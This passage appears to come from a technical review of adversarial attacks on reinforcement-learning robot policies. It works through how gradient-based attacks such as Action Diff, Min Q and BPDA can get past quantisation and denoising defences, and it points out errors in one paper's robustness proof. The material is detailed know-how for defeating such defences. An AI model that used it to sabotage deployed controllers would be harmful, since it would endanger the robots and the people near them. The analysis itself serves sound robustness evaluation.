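A quantiser's output is constant inside each cell, so its derivative there is zero. At the edge of a cell, the output jumps and the derivative is undefined.

Suppose a policy maps one reading to one action. The preprocessing step $T$ rounds the reading to the nearest multiple of 0.2, so the cell edges lie at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on. The network outputs a Gaussian action with mean $\mu(x) = 3x$ and standard deviation $\sigma = 0.3$, and the attacker's budget is $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

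| True reading | Readings within budget | Mean action without rounding | Mean action with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.60, movable by up to 0.15 | 0.60, not movable |
| 0.28 | 0.23 to 0.33 | 0.84, movable by up to 0.15 | 0.60, or 1.20 if the reading passes 0.30 |

At a reading of 0.20, rounding removes every perturbation the attacker can make. At 0.28, it turns a change of at most 0.15 in the mean action into a change of 0.6, or two standard deviations. The derivative of the composed policy is zero at both readings, so the attacker can't use it to tell which one is vulnerable.

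Rounding also doesn't make the average change smaller in this example. If the reading is equally likely to be anywhere in its cell, an attacker who always pushes upwards crosses an edge a quarter of the time. Each crossing changes the mean action by 0.6, so the average change is 0.15, the same as without rounding. An attacker who knows where the edges are can push towards the nearer one and cross it half the time, for an average change of 0.3. Rounding replaces constant small errors with occasional large ones, and which of these harms a robot's performance more depends on the task.

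### The straight-through estimator

The straight-through estimator runs the quantiser forward as it is but treats it as the identity when computing gradients. The attacker replaces $J_T$ with the identity matrix and uses

$$\nabla_{\tilde s}\,L\big(T(\tilde s)\big) \approx \nabla_x L(x)\Big|_{x=T(\tilde s)}.$$

The gray-box attacker also uses the identity as the Jacobian, so the two gradients differ only in where the attacker evaluates them. In the example, an attacker who wants a larger action gets a slope of 3 at both readings. The attack succeeds from 0.28 because it raises the reading past 0.30. From 0.20 it reaches only 0.25, which does not increase the action, but no available perturbation would do better.

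This estimator has two weaknesses. First, it doesn't depend on where the cell edges are. As long as $\tilde s$ stays in one cell, $T(\tilde s)$ doesn't change, so for most objectives the estimated gradient doesn't change either. (For the KL objective of Action Diff, it is zero throughout the starting cell.) With sign steps, the attack therefore moves toward one corner of the box. If that corner is in the starting cell, the search ends there, even if another corner is in a different cell.

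Second, the slope at a bin value can differ from the change between that value and the next, as with the wavy function $g$ described earlier. The straight-through estimator evaluates the slope at a bin value, so an attacker using it can still push the reading the wrong way.

Luu and colleagues specify this identity rule for vector quantisation but give no backward rule for rounding. Training the policy doesn't require one, because the trained weights all come after $T$ and K-means fits the codebook separately. A backward rule matters mainly to an attacker who wants a gradient with respect to the raw readings. PyTorch's built-in rounding function has a derivative of zero, so a white-box attack that used it unchanged would never move a reading away from its starting point.

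A quantiser's missing derivative stops only the attacks that use it. In the example, when the true reading is 0.28, an observation of 0.31 doubles the mean action, however the attacker finds that observation. The paper nevertheless argues that quantisers resist white-box attacks because they aren't differentiable, and *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (Luu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument for a related defence. Gradient masking occurs when a defence appears robust because the attack's gradient is useless, although harmful inputs still exist. Athalye and colleagues call such missing or incorrect gradients "shattered".

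### BPDA and the choice of a substitute

Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker picks a differentiable function $g$ that approximates $T$. The forward pass still uses $T$, but the backward pass uses the Jacobian of $g$. The straight-through estimator is the special case where $g$ is the identity.

BPDA is easy to apply. *advertorch v0.1* (Ding, Wang and Jin, 2019) includes a PyTorch wrapper that takes the defence and a substitute function and returns a module with the defence's forward pass and the substitute's backward pass. Athalye and colleagues stress that the forward pass should stay exact. When they used the substitute in both directions, the attack was many times less effective or didn't work at all. Because each step is slightly wrong, BPDA tends to need more iterations than an attack with true gradients.

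If no simple formula approximates $T$, the attacker can train a network to do so. *Keep It Real* did this for a diffusion defence, using pairs of images from before and after denoising. That experiment took about 2,000 GPU hours, much of it to produce the training pairs. Approximating a denoiser for robot sensor readings would presumably take much less compute.

BPDA fails when the slopes of $g$ differ from the way $T$ responds to changes in its input. With the two-sensor denoiser above, an attacker who uses the identity as the substitute gets $(2,-1)$ again and makes the same useless change as the gray-box attacker. BPDA also performed poorly against DiffPure, a diffusion defence for images. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that DiffPure's accuracy was about 81 per cent under BPDA, but only about 47 per cent when the attack used gradients through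 the denoising process. An evaluation that relied on BPDA would therefore have greatly overstated the defence's robustness. The real derivative is available for the denoisers of Luu and colleagues, so there is no reason to replace it.

### Soft quantisation and random rounding

Another substitute for a quantiser is a smoothed version of it. Soft quantisation replaces the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of all the entries $c_k$:

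$$T_\tau(s) = \sum_k p_k(s)\,c_k, \qquad p_k(s) = \frac{\exp(-\|s-c_k\|^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(-\|s-c_j\|^2/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets the amount of smoothing, and as it approaches zero the average turns back into the nearest entry. Differentiating gives

$$J_{T_\tau}(s) = \frac{2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{Cov}_p(c),$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}_p(c)$ is the covariance matrix of the codebook entries under the weights $p_k$. The slope is large where two or more entries have substantial weight, which is near the edges of cells.

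In the one-dimensional example with $\tau = 0.01$, the slope is 1.7 at the vulnerable reading (0.28) and 0.28 at the safe reading (0.20). With $\tau = 0.001$, the slopes fall to 0.027 and less than $10^{-15}$, so the gradient has almost vanished again. If the attacker raises $\tau$, the slope approaches 1 everywhere, provided the bins extend far enough in both directions. So for evenly spaced bins, the straight-through estimator is the high-temperature limit of soft quantisation.

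Soft quantisation adds little when the transformation rounds each reading separately. Its Jacobian is diagonal with positive entries, so if the attacker uses sign steps and keeps the forward pass exact, the step direction is the same as with the straight-through estimator. The larger slope at 0.28 would help an attacker who had to divide a limited total perturbation among the readings, but a box constraint allows a change of up to $\varepsilon$ in every reading.

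It can help more against vector quantisation, where a cell's neighbours lie in particular directions. Multiplying the network's gradient by the covariance matrix turns it towards nearby codebook entries that would change the objective in the desired direction. The attacker must still choose $\tau$, and a single value may be too small in the middle of a large cell and too large where entries are close together.

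Some systems add random noise to a reading before rounding it, a technique called dithering. If the noise is uniform and one bin wide, the average rounded value equals the original reading, so its slope is 1. But each draw is still a step function with zero slope between jumps, so an attacker who averages the gradients of many draws gets zero. Expectation over transformation relies on the gradient of the average equaling the average of the gradients. This requires the function to be continuous for each draw, and rounding makes it jump. Applying the straight-through estimator to each draw gives exactly the right slope for the average rounded value.

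### Searching without gradients

Some quantisers leave so few possible inputs to the policy network that an attacker can try them all instead of using gradients. On Hopper, the bins are twice as wide as the budget, so each of the 11 readings can take at most two rounded values. The attacker can therefore find the best input for any one-step objective by checking at most $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ inputs. The same calculation gives up to 131,072 inputs on Walker2d and 28,561 on Inverted Pendulum. A full search is infeasible on Ant, where each of the 111 readings can take up to seven values.

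With vector quantisation there is an exact test for whether the attacker can leave the current cell. Suppose $s$ belongs to entry $c_j$. Some allowed perturbation takes the observation out of the cell if and only if another entry $c_k$ satisfies

$$\|s-c_k\|_2^2 - \|s-c_j\|_2^2 < 2\,\varepsilon\,\|c_k-c_j\|_1 .$$

The left side measures how much closer $s$ is to its own entry, and the right side is the most that a perturbation in the box can change that difference. In the example, when the state is 0.28 and the neighbouring entry is 0.4, the left side is 0.008 and the right side is 0.02, so the attacker can switch the entry to 0.4. When the state is 0.20, the left side rises to 0.04, which is more than the perturbation can overcome. Running this test on the states of an episode would show how often the codebook blocks an attack, without any assumption about gradients.

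This could well happen often, because a codebook of 500,000 entries is coarser than it sounds. Spread evenly over Hopper's 11 readings, it would allow only about 3.3 values per reading, and over Ant's 111 readings about 1.1. A walking robot visits only a small part of the possible states, so the entries are probably closer together in that part. Luu, Nguyen and colleagues instead gave each reading its own learned codebook of 8 or 16 values. This is equivalent to rounding with unevenly spaced bins, and the attacker can push readings across the bin edges one at a time.

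### Proposition 1 and its limits

Luu and colleagues support their defences with a theoretical bound. Let $T_t$ be the transformation used in training and $T_d$ the one used after deployment, and let $\Psi^*$ be the optimal adversary. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the policy outputs a Gaussian whose variance doesn't depend on the state. It also assumes that the network is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its mean output changes by at most a constant $\Lambda$ times the change in its input. Under these conditions,

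$$\max_{s}\Big\{V^{\pi\circ T_t}(s) - V^{\pi\circ T_d\circ\Psi^*}(s)\Big\} \le \zeta\,\max_{s}\,\max_{\tilde s\in B_\varepsilon(s)} \big\|T_t(s)-T_d(\tilde s)\big\|_2 .$$

The left side is the largest loss of value the adversary can cause. The right side is a constant times the largest distance between a transformed clean state and a transformed perturbed one.

The proof has four steps.

1. The bound of Zhang and colleagues limits the loss of value to a constant $\kappa$ times the largest total variation distance between the clean and perturbed action distributions.
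2. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$.
3. For two Gaussians with the same fixed variance, the KL divergence is at most a constant $c$ times the squared distance between their means.
4. By the Lipschitz assumption, the distance between the means is at most $\Lambda$ times the distance between the network's inputs, which are $T_t(s)$ and $T_d(\tilde s)$.

Multiplying these together gives $\zeta = \kappa\Lambda\sqrt{c/2}$. The paper prints $\sqrt{\Lambda}$ instead of $\Lambda$ because step 4 omits the square on the constant. This makes the printed value too small whenever $\Lambda$ is greater than 1. In the one-dimensional example without rounding, $\Lambda = 3$ and a perturbation of 0.05 causes a total variation distance of 0.20. The corrected formula gives an upper bound of 0.25, but the printed one gives 0.14, which is below the actual distance.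 The paper also describes $\zeta$ as independent of the policy, although $\Lambda$ and $c$ both depend on it.

Even the corrected bound is still not very informative about actual returns, because it contains the very large constant $\kappa$. At a discount of 0.99, it is informative in the example only if transformed states stay within about 0.002 of each other. With a grid spacing of 0.2, that happens only if the attacker can't move any state across an edge.

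The constant-variance assumption doesn't fit the experiments either. SAC's standard deviation varies with the state, so an attack can change the action distribution without changing its mean. If a perturbation reduces $\sigma$ from 0.3 to 0.1 and the mean stays the same, the KL divergence is about 2.9, but step 3 would give zero. Also limiting how fast $\sigma$ changes and how small it can get could repair the proof, though the constant would be different.

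The maximum over all states is a more serious problem for the argument because it includes states at cell edges, where quantisation increases the distance. In the example, rounding raises the worst distance from 0.05 to 0.2, which makes the bound four times larger. The same calculation for the five tasks, again assuming common units, gives the following worst cases for a single reading.

| Task | Bin width | Largest change without rounding | Largest change with rounding |
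|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Hopper | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.15 |
| Ant | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Inverted Pendulum | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Reacher | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Rounding doesn't reduce the worst case on any of the environments. Vulnerable states are also common on Hopper and Walker2d, because the bins there are exactly twice as wide as the attack budget. The attacker can push every reading across one bin edge unless it lies at the exact centre of a bin.

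Other quantisers have much the same limit. If $T$ roughly preserves the state's position, then as the state moves to a distant one in steps the size of the budget, $T(s)$ must cover about the same distance in the same number of steps. At least one step must therefore move $T(s)$ by about as much as it moves the raw state. A transformation can avoid this only if it discards large differences between states or if the robot never visits the states in between.

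If two possible states differ by $2\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ readings, the observation halfway between them is within the attack budget of both. A denoiser that uses only this observation must return the same estimate for both states, so it will be wrong by at least $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ for one of them. The worst-case error without a denoiser is also $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. A denoiser can improve on this only if no two such states occur, or if it has other information to tell them apart. DMBP also uses the previous action and its earlier estimates, but the attacker has been influencing those estimates too.

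Luu, Nguyen and colleagues measured how far attacks moved the quantised inputs and how much return the policies lost, and found a high rank correlation between the two. This supports using the distance in the proposition as a rough guide to performance. But if they pooled attacks with different budgets, much of the correlation could have come from larger budgets increasing both quantities. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) found that a diffusion denoiser brought clean and attacked images closer together at all three budgets tested. Both papers measured distances that particular attacks produced, whereas the bound depends on the largest distance that any attack could produce.

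## The action-difference attack

Zhang and colleagues derived Action Diff from their bound on the loss of value. The bound implies that an adversary can greatly reduce the policy's value only if some allowed perturbation produces a large total variation distance between the policy's clean and perturbed action distributions. Action Diff searches for such a perturbation at each time step. An attacker can compute these perturbations for stored states without running the robot.

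The bound doesn't guarantee that such a perturbation will lower the return. A defender can't conclude much from a failed attack either, because the bound depends on the largest distance anywhere in the box, and PGD may not find it.

The attack has several names. Zhang and colleagues call it maximal action difference (MAD). *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that act from images using a learned model of their surroundings, expands MAD as "maximum action deviation". *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for similar agents in continuous control, calls its version the policy divergence attack and argues that a single sampled action is too narrow a target because the policy outputs a distribution.

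All these versions maximise the KL divergence instead of the total variation distance, because the KL divergence of two Gaussians has a simple formula with simple derivatives. If the perturbation doesn't affect the standard deviations, the two measures are related by

$$D_{TV} = 2\,\Phi\big(\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}\,\big) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. Each rises with the other, so the same observation maximises both. (Sun and colleagues justify the switch with the inequality $D_{TV} \le D_{KL}^2$, which is wrong for small divergences. At a KL divergence of 0.125 the distance is 0.20, while the square is only 0.016.) The total variation distance can't exceed 1, however, and it has already reached 0.99 when the KL divergence is 12.5. An attack that keeps raising the KL divergence beyond that point adds almost nothing to the quantity in the theorem.

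### The gradient with and without the transformation

The KL divergence depends on the perturbed observation through the mean $\tilde\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\tilde\sigma_i$ of each action coordinate. Differentiating the closed form given earlier yields

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial \tilde\mu_i} = \frac{\tilde\mu_i - \mu_i}{\tilde\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial D_{KL}}{\partial \tilde\sigma_i} = \frac{\tilde\sigma_i^2 - \sigma_i^2 - (\tilde\mu_i-\mu_i)^2}{\tilde\sigma_i^3}.$$

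If the standard deviations are the same in every state, only the means matter. Let $J_\mu$ be the Jacobian of the network's mean output and $\Sigma$ the diagonal matrix of variances. The gray-box attacker then computes

$$\nabla_{\tilde s} D_{KL} = J_\mu(\tilde s)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\tilde s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

and the white-box attacker computes

$$\nabla_{\tilde s} D_{KL} = J_T(\tilde s)^\top\,J_\mu(T(\tilde s))^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(T(\tilde s))-\mu(T(s))\big).$$

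The rightmost factor in both formulas is the change in the mean action caused by the current perturbation. The formulas divide this change by the variances and then backpropagate the result to the readings. Action Diff therefore amplifies any existing change, and the direction of the first change can determine where the search ends.

The one-dimensional policy from the previous section shows this. Its mean action is $3x$, its standard deviation is 0.3, the true reading is 0.28 and the budget is 0.05. Without rounding, the gradient is $100\,(\tilde s - 0.28)$. A search that starts slightly above 0.28 climbs to 0.33, and one that starts slightly below it descends to 0.23. The KL divergence is 0.125 at both ends, but the effects on the robot could be very different. For example, raising a torque might tip the robot over while lowering it steadies the robot. Whenever the mean is roughly linear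 inside the box, opposite perturbations have roughly equal KL divergence, so the Action Diff objective does not distinguish the harmful one from the other.

### Why the search can't start at the true state

When $\tilde s = s$, the perturbed and clean distributions are the same, so the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero and both derivatives above are zero. A gradient search that starts there never moves, since the sign of zero is zero. Adding a differentiable transformation doesn't help, because the change in the mean action is still zero.

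Luu and colleagues nevertheless give the starting point as $\tilde s^0 = s$, together with the projection on the gradient discussed earlier. If they had run the formula as printed, Action Diff would have shown every policy the true state and done no harm. But their undefended Ant policies lost more than 90 per cent of their return under the attack, so the code presumably differs from the formula, most likely by adding noise that the paper leaves out. *CIVA* also prints a starting perturbation of zero, followed by sign steps.

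Noise is the most likely omission because the original attack appears to have included it. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) attacks policies that must respect safety limits. Its version of MAD uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which the paper describes as the same optimiser Zhang and colleagues used. This optimiser adds Gaussian noise to the gradient at every step. Each step shifts every reading by the gradient term plus random noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\eta/\beta}$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\beta$ controls the noise. The first step from the true state is all noise, and later steps have a gradient to follow. This version projects the observation, so the result stays in the box.

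An implementation could also leave the true state by accident. This can happen if it estimates the KL divergence from one action $a$ sampled from the clean distribution, as $\log\pi(a\,|\,s) - \log\pi(a\,|\,\tilde s)$. The gradient of this estimate at $\tilde s = s$ has mean zero but is almost never exactly zero for a single sample. In the one-dimensional example it is $-10\,\xi$, where $\xi$ is the standard Gaussian draw behind the action. Small numerical errors can have a similar effect when the attack uses sign steps, because the sign function turns even a gradient of $10^{-9}$ into a full-sized step.

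Other objectives don't need a random start. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) starts PGD at the true state and takes ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$. This works because the attack maximises a cross-entropy loss, which increases as the policy becomes less likely to choose its preferred action, and that probability usually has a non-zero gradient at the true state.

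A search with a random start can end in different places on different runs. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) measured this variation for policies trained to resist attacks. For each of 50,000 states in each environment, it ran seven steps of PGD from 50 random points in the box and compared the resulting action distributions using the KL divergence. Different starting points could produce quite different distributions midway through training, but large differences were rare once training had converged. The policies of Luu and colleagues had no adversarial training, so a single random start may well have understated what Action Diff could do to them. Repeating the search and keeping the observation with the largest KL divergence would take more computation but would be a fairer test.

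### Flat cells

With a quantiser, the gradient is zero at the true state $s$ and at every other $\tilde s$ in the same cell. The network receives the same input for both states, so $\mu(T(\tilde s))-\mu(T(s))$ is exactly zero. The straight-through estimator doesn't help, because it replaces only the Jacobian of $T$, which is still multiplied by this zero difference. A white-box attacker can therefore have no gradient in places where a gray-box attacker has one.

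In the one-dimensional example with rounding, pushing the reading from 0.28 past the cell edge at 0.30 gives a KL divergence of 2.0, compared with at most 0.125 without rounding. The table shows the outcome if both attackers start at a uniformly random point in the box and take enough sign steps to reach its ends, with the white-box attacker using the straight-through estimator.

| Starting point | Share of starts | Gray-box search ends at | White-box search ends at |
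|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 to 0.28 | 50% | 0.23, same action | its starting point, same action |
| 0.28 to 0.30 | 20% | 0.33, KL divergence 2.0 | its starting point, same action |
| 0.30 to 0.33 | 30% | 0.33, KL divergence 2.0 | 0.33, KL divergence 2.0 |

The gray-box attacker succeeds half the time and the white-box attacker only 30 per cent, even though the white-box attacker has more information. The difference comes from starting points between 0.28 and 0.30, where the bare network's output has already risen a little, so the gray-box search keeps going up and crosses an edge it has no information about. The rounded output hasn't changed at those points, so the white-box search stays where it is.

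The amount of starting noise matters much more here than for a smooth policy. With sign steps, a smooth policy needs only enough noise to make the gradient non-zero, so a standard deviation of 0.001 is ample. In the rounded example, the edge is 20 standard deviations away at that noise level, so the noise would practically never cross it. Langevin noise accumulates, but ten steps spread it only about $\sqrt{10}$ times as far as one, so each step would need a standard deviation of about 0.006 for the typical spread to match the distance to the edge.

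*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* also stops the search early if a step changes both the critic's estimate and the observation by less than set thresholds. Inside a quantisation cell the action doesn't change, so neither does the critic's estimate. Against a quantised policy with small noise, this rule could stop the search after its first step.

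For a robot with many readings and simple rounding, a uniform random start largely solves the problem. Suppose Hopper's bins and budget are in the same units, and each reading is equally likely to be anywhere in its bin, independently of the others. A uniform random perturbation then moves each reading to a neighbouring bin a quarter of the time, so all 11 readings stay in their bins only $0.75^{11}$ of the time, or about 4 per cent. Once one reading crosses an edge, the mean action normally changes, and the straight-through gradient points the other readings in a direction that should increase the change.

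Vector quantisation is harder for a random start to overcome, because leaving a cell may require many readings to move together. Let $v$ be the difference between a neighbouring codebook entry and the current one. A perturbation $\delta$ brings the observation closer to the neighbour in proportion to $\delta\cdot v$. The best perturbation in the box gives $\delta\cdot v = \varepsilon\|v\|_1$, whereas for a uniform random one $\delta\cdot v$ has a standard deviation of $\varepsilon\|v\|_2/\sqrt3$. If the entries differ equally in all $n$ readings, the best perturbation gets $\sqrt{3n}$ times as far as a typical random one, or about 5.7 times for Hopper and 18 for Ant. A cell may have many neighbours, which makes it easier to reach one by chance, but random starts might still miss many states that a well-chosen perturbation could push out of their cell, and those states would look safe.

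Luu and colleagues don't report how their search moved away from the true state, so it is unclear how often this happened to them. On most tasks, vector-quantised policies kept a slightly higher return under their white-box Action Diff than under the gray-box version. A stalled search would tend to produce this gap, though chance could explain much of it.

An attacker who knows about the flat cells can get around them by starting with a different objective, such as raising or lowering one coordinate of the mean action. The straight-through gradient of that objective isn't zero at the true state. In the rounded example its slope is 3, and a search that raises the action moves from 0.28 past 0.30. Hopper has three motors, so six searches would cover both directions for each, and the attacker could then continue with Action Diff from the best result. The attacker could also run the gray-box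 attack first and start from its result. If the attacker keeps the observation with the largest KL divergence on the deployed policy, the combined attack is at least as good by that measure as the gray-box attack alone.

### What the KL divergence doesn't measure

The tanh in a SAC policy does not change the KL divergence, so an attacker can compute it from the unsquashed means. The physical effect of a given divergence depends heavily on those means. The examples below use a standard deviation of 0.2 and apply tanh to the means.

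| Clean mean | Perturbed mean | KL divergence | Clean action | Perturbed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 12.5 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 6 | 112.5 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0 | 112.5 | 0.995 | 0 |

Moving the mean from 3 to 4 has four times the KL divergence of moving it from 0 to 0.5, but barely changes the motor's output. The last two rows are worse for the attacker because Action Diff rates them as equally good, although one leaves the motor at full power and the other turns it off. If a policy often drives its motors close to their limits, an attack that starts in a random direction may use much of its budget pushing them towards limits they have already reached.

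The action-difference attack maximises the squared difference between the squashed mean actions instead of the KL divergence. This objective measures the change in the motor commands, but tanh is so flat near its limits that a motor close to its limit has little influence on the gradient when others are in the middle of their range. The KL divergence avoids this problem because its gradient doesn't pass through tanh. An attacker could search with the KL divergence from several starting points and then choose the result with the largest difference in squashed actions.

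Dividing by the variance also makes the attack favour motors whose actions the policy varies least. If one motor has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another has one of 0.4, shifting the first mean by 0.1 produces the same KL divergence, 0.5, as shifting the second by 0.4. The low-variance motors may be the ones that need precise control, in which case the weighting helps the attacker, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

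A perturbation can also increase the KL divergence without moving the mean. *ARB4WM* notes that its attack can work by altering the standard deviation, and expects this to make actions unstable. Because Action Diff puts the clean distribution first in the formula, reducing the standard deviation raises the divergence more than increasing it by the same factor. Reducing it from 0.3 to 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 2.9, while increasing it from 0.3 to 0.9 gives only 0.65. The attack is therefore biased toward perturbations that make the policy less random, which may do no harm. Changing only the standard deviation has no effect on a robot that always uses the mean action, though it would have some effect in the test procedure of Luu and colleagues, where the policy samples its action.

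Even a better measure of the change in action wouldn't show how that change affects the return. Sun and colleagues prove this by constructing an environment and a policy for which a perturbation with the largest possible divergence isn't the most harmful one. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a practical reason to expect the same elsewhere. An agent can often choose a different action and still do about as well in the long run, as when a robot steers around the other side of an obstacle.

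### Comparing distributions with the Bhattacharyya distance

Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, propose a variant called distribution-aware projected gradient descent, or DAPGD. They object to attacks that sample one action and then push the policy away from it. In continuous control, the policy can respond by choosing a neighbouring action that works nearly as well. The gradient also depends on which action the attacker happened to sample. DAPGD instead compares the whole clean distribution with the whole perturbed one, as Action Diff does, but replaces the KL divergence with the Bhattacharyya distance

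$$D_B(p,q) = -\log\int\sqrt{p(a)\,q(a)}\,da,$$

which is zero when $p$ and $q$ coincide and grows as they overlap less. For Gaussians with independent coordinates it equals

$$D_B = \sum_i\left[\frac{(\mu_i-\tilde\mu_i)^2}{4(\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_i^2)} + \frac12\log\frac{\sigma_i^2+\tilde\sigma_i^2}{2\sigma_i\tilde\sigma_i}\right].$$

This distance is also smallest when $\tilde s = s$, so DAPGD needs a random start too. Duan and colleagues use Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.001, followed by 50 or 100 steps. That is enough for the smooth policies they attack, but against a quantiser it would leave nearly every search in its starting cell.

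The Bhattacharyya distance is the same in either order and doesn't favour narrower distributions as strongly as Action Diff does. If the mean stays the same, reducing a standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.1 or increasing it from 0.3 to 0.9 gives a distance of 0.26. But if the perturbation doesn't change the standard deviations, the distance is exactly a quarter of the KL divergence, so an attack with sign steps would follow the same path under either measure. The distance doesn't solve the problem with tanh either, since an invertible map leaves it unchanged.

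Duan and colleagues tested DAPGD on three navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated environments in which robots must avoid hazards. They attacked policies trained with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, using a budget of 0.1. They report that DAPGD lowered the policies' reward more, on average, than competing attacks did.

Duan and colleagues compared the Bhattacharyya distance with other measures of difference, including the KL divergence, on only one of the three tasks, Button. The comparison is hard to interpret without knowing whether the victims' standard deviations depend on the state. Many TRPO implementations learn one standard deviation per action coordinate and use it in every state. If the victims were trained this way, the Bhattacharyya distance and the KL divergence would differ only by a factor of four, and any gap between their results must come from chance or from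 details of the search. The choice could matter more for a SAC policy, whose standard deviations vary with the state, but these tests didn't include one.

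## Attacks that minimise a value estimate: Min Q and Robust Sarsa

Action Diff measures how far an observation moves the policy's action, but not whether the move does any harm. Min Q uses the critic to judge the harm. At each time step the white-box attacker solves

$$\min_{\tilde s\in B_\varepsilon(s)} Q\big(s,\,\pi(T(\tilde s))\big),$$

so that the deployed policy takes the action with the lowest estimated return in the true state. An accurate critic can tell a torque that tips the robot over from one that steadies it, so the attacker can pick the harmful one.

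This objective still differs from the return under a sustained attack. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is defined for a policy that chooses all later actions from true readings, so Min Q picks each perturbation as if it were the last. SAC's critic also differs from the return because its training target includes a bonus for the randomness of future actions. An attacker who minimises it will partly steer the robot towards states where the policy acts less randomly, even if this doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

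### From the worst action to Min Q

The idea of minimising a value estimate comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues, 2017), which defines an attack as any perturbation that makes the agent more likely to take the worst action, the one with the lowest Q value in its current state. When the set of actions is finite, the attacker can simply raise the probability of the worst one. The paper contrasts this with the attack of Huang and colleagues, which makes the best action less likely. The lost probability might then go to the second-best action, which may be nearly as good.

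For continuous actions, Pattanaik and colleagues attacked policies trained with DDPG, an algorithm that learns a deterministic policy and a critic together. Their simplest attack draws several random perturbations, passes each perturbed state through the policy, and keeps the perturbation whose resulting action the critic rates lowest in the true state. It uses no gradients, so it would work just as well on a policy that quantises its input.

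Their second attack does use a gradient, but not that of the objective above. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it feeds the perturbed observation to the critic as well as to the policy, which gives

$$\nabla_{\tilde s}\,Q\big(\tilde s,\pi(\tilde s)\big) = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial s} + \left(\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial \tilde s}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}.$$

The first term measures how much the robot's value estimate would change if the robot were in a slightly different state. The attacker can't change the actual state, so this term only distorts the search direction. The attack then samples points along that direction and keeps the one with the lowest $Q(s,\pi(\tilde s))$, which corrects some of the error. Zhang and colleagues call the term a "glitch". Their version holds the critic's state input at $s$ and takes a series of small steps, which they found more successful.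 Luu and colleagues also hold the critic's state input at $s$ and credit the attack to the 2017 paper.

Pattanaik and colleagues scale the readings to between 0 and 1 and limit the perturbation's overall length, $\|\tilde s - s\|_2$, while the later papers limit each reading's change separately. If the overall length is limited to $\varepsilon$, an attacker who shifts all 111 of Ant's readings equally can move each by only about $0.095\,\varepsilon$.

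### The gradient as a product of four factors

Suppose the attacker works with the policy's squashed mean action, $a = \tanh(\mu(T(\tilde s)))$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{\tilde s}\,Q = J_T(\tilde s)^\top\; J_\mu(T(\tilde s))^\top\; \mathrm{diag}\big(1-\tanh^2\mu(T(\tilde s))\big)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a).$$

The factors, from right to left, are the critic's gradient with respect to the action, the derivative of tanh, the Jacobian of the policy network and the Jacobian of the transformation.

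$T$ affects only the policy's part of this formula, because Luu and colleagues give their critics the clean, untransformed state as input. No gradient flows through that input. The critic can also distinguish two states that a quantiser merges, so the attacker may push in different directions from those states even though the policy acts identically in both.

The tanh factor in Min Q's gradient, which Action Diff's gradient lacks, gives very little weight to motors near their limits. Min Q therefore uses little of its budget to push motors further past their limits, but it gives just as little weight to pulling such a motor back, which might be the most damaging change available. In single-precision arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 9, so the slope is exactly zero. If every motor were that far past its limit, the search could not start.

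### Inside a quantiser cell

Against a quantiser, the attacker uses the straight-through estimator, which replaces $J_T$ with the identity. While $\tilde s$ stays in its starting cell, $T(\tilde s)$ is constant, so the other three factors of the gradient are too. Action Diff has zero gradient there, but Min Q's gradient depends on the critic's slope at the current action, which is usually nonzero. Min Q can therefore leave the true state without a random start, and with sign steps it keeps moving in the same direction until a reading crosses a cell edge.

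The earlier one-dimensional policy rounds its reading to the nearest multiple of 0.2 and outputs a mean action of $3x$, without tanh. Suppose its critic is $Q = -(a-0.5)^2$. At a true reading of 0.28, the network receives 0.2, the action is 0.6 and $Q$ is −0.01. Multiplying the critic's slope of −0.2 by the policy's slope of 3 gives a gradient of −0.6, so the attacker raises the reading to lower $Q$. The first step of 0.02 reaches the rounding edge at 0.30, where the gradient is negative whichever way the quantiser rounds. The second reaches 0.32, so the network receives 0.4, the action jumps to 1.2 and $Q$ falls to −0.49. The white-box Action Diff search in the previous section crossed this edge from only 30 per cent of its random starting points.

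The extra term in the 2017 gradient could make this attack fail. If the critic also gave higher values to higher readings, with $Q = s-(a-0.5)^2$, the 2017 gradient would be $1-0.6 = 0.4$. The attacker would then lower the reading to 0.23 and leave the action unchanged.

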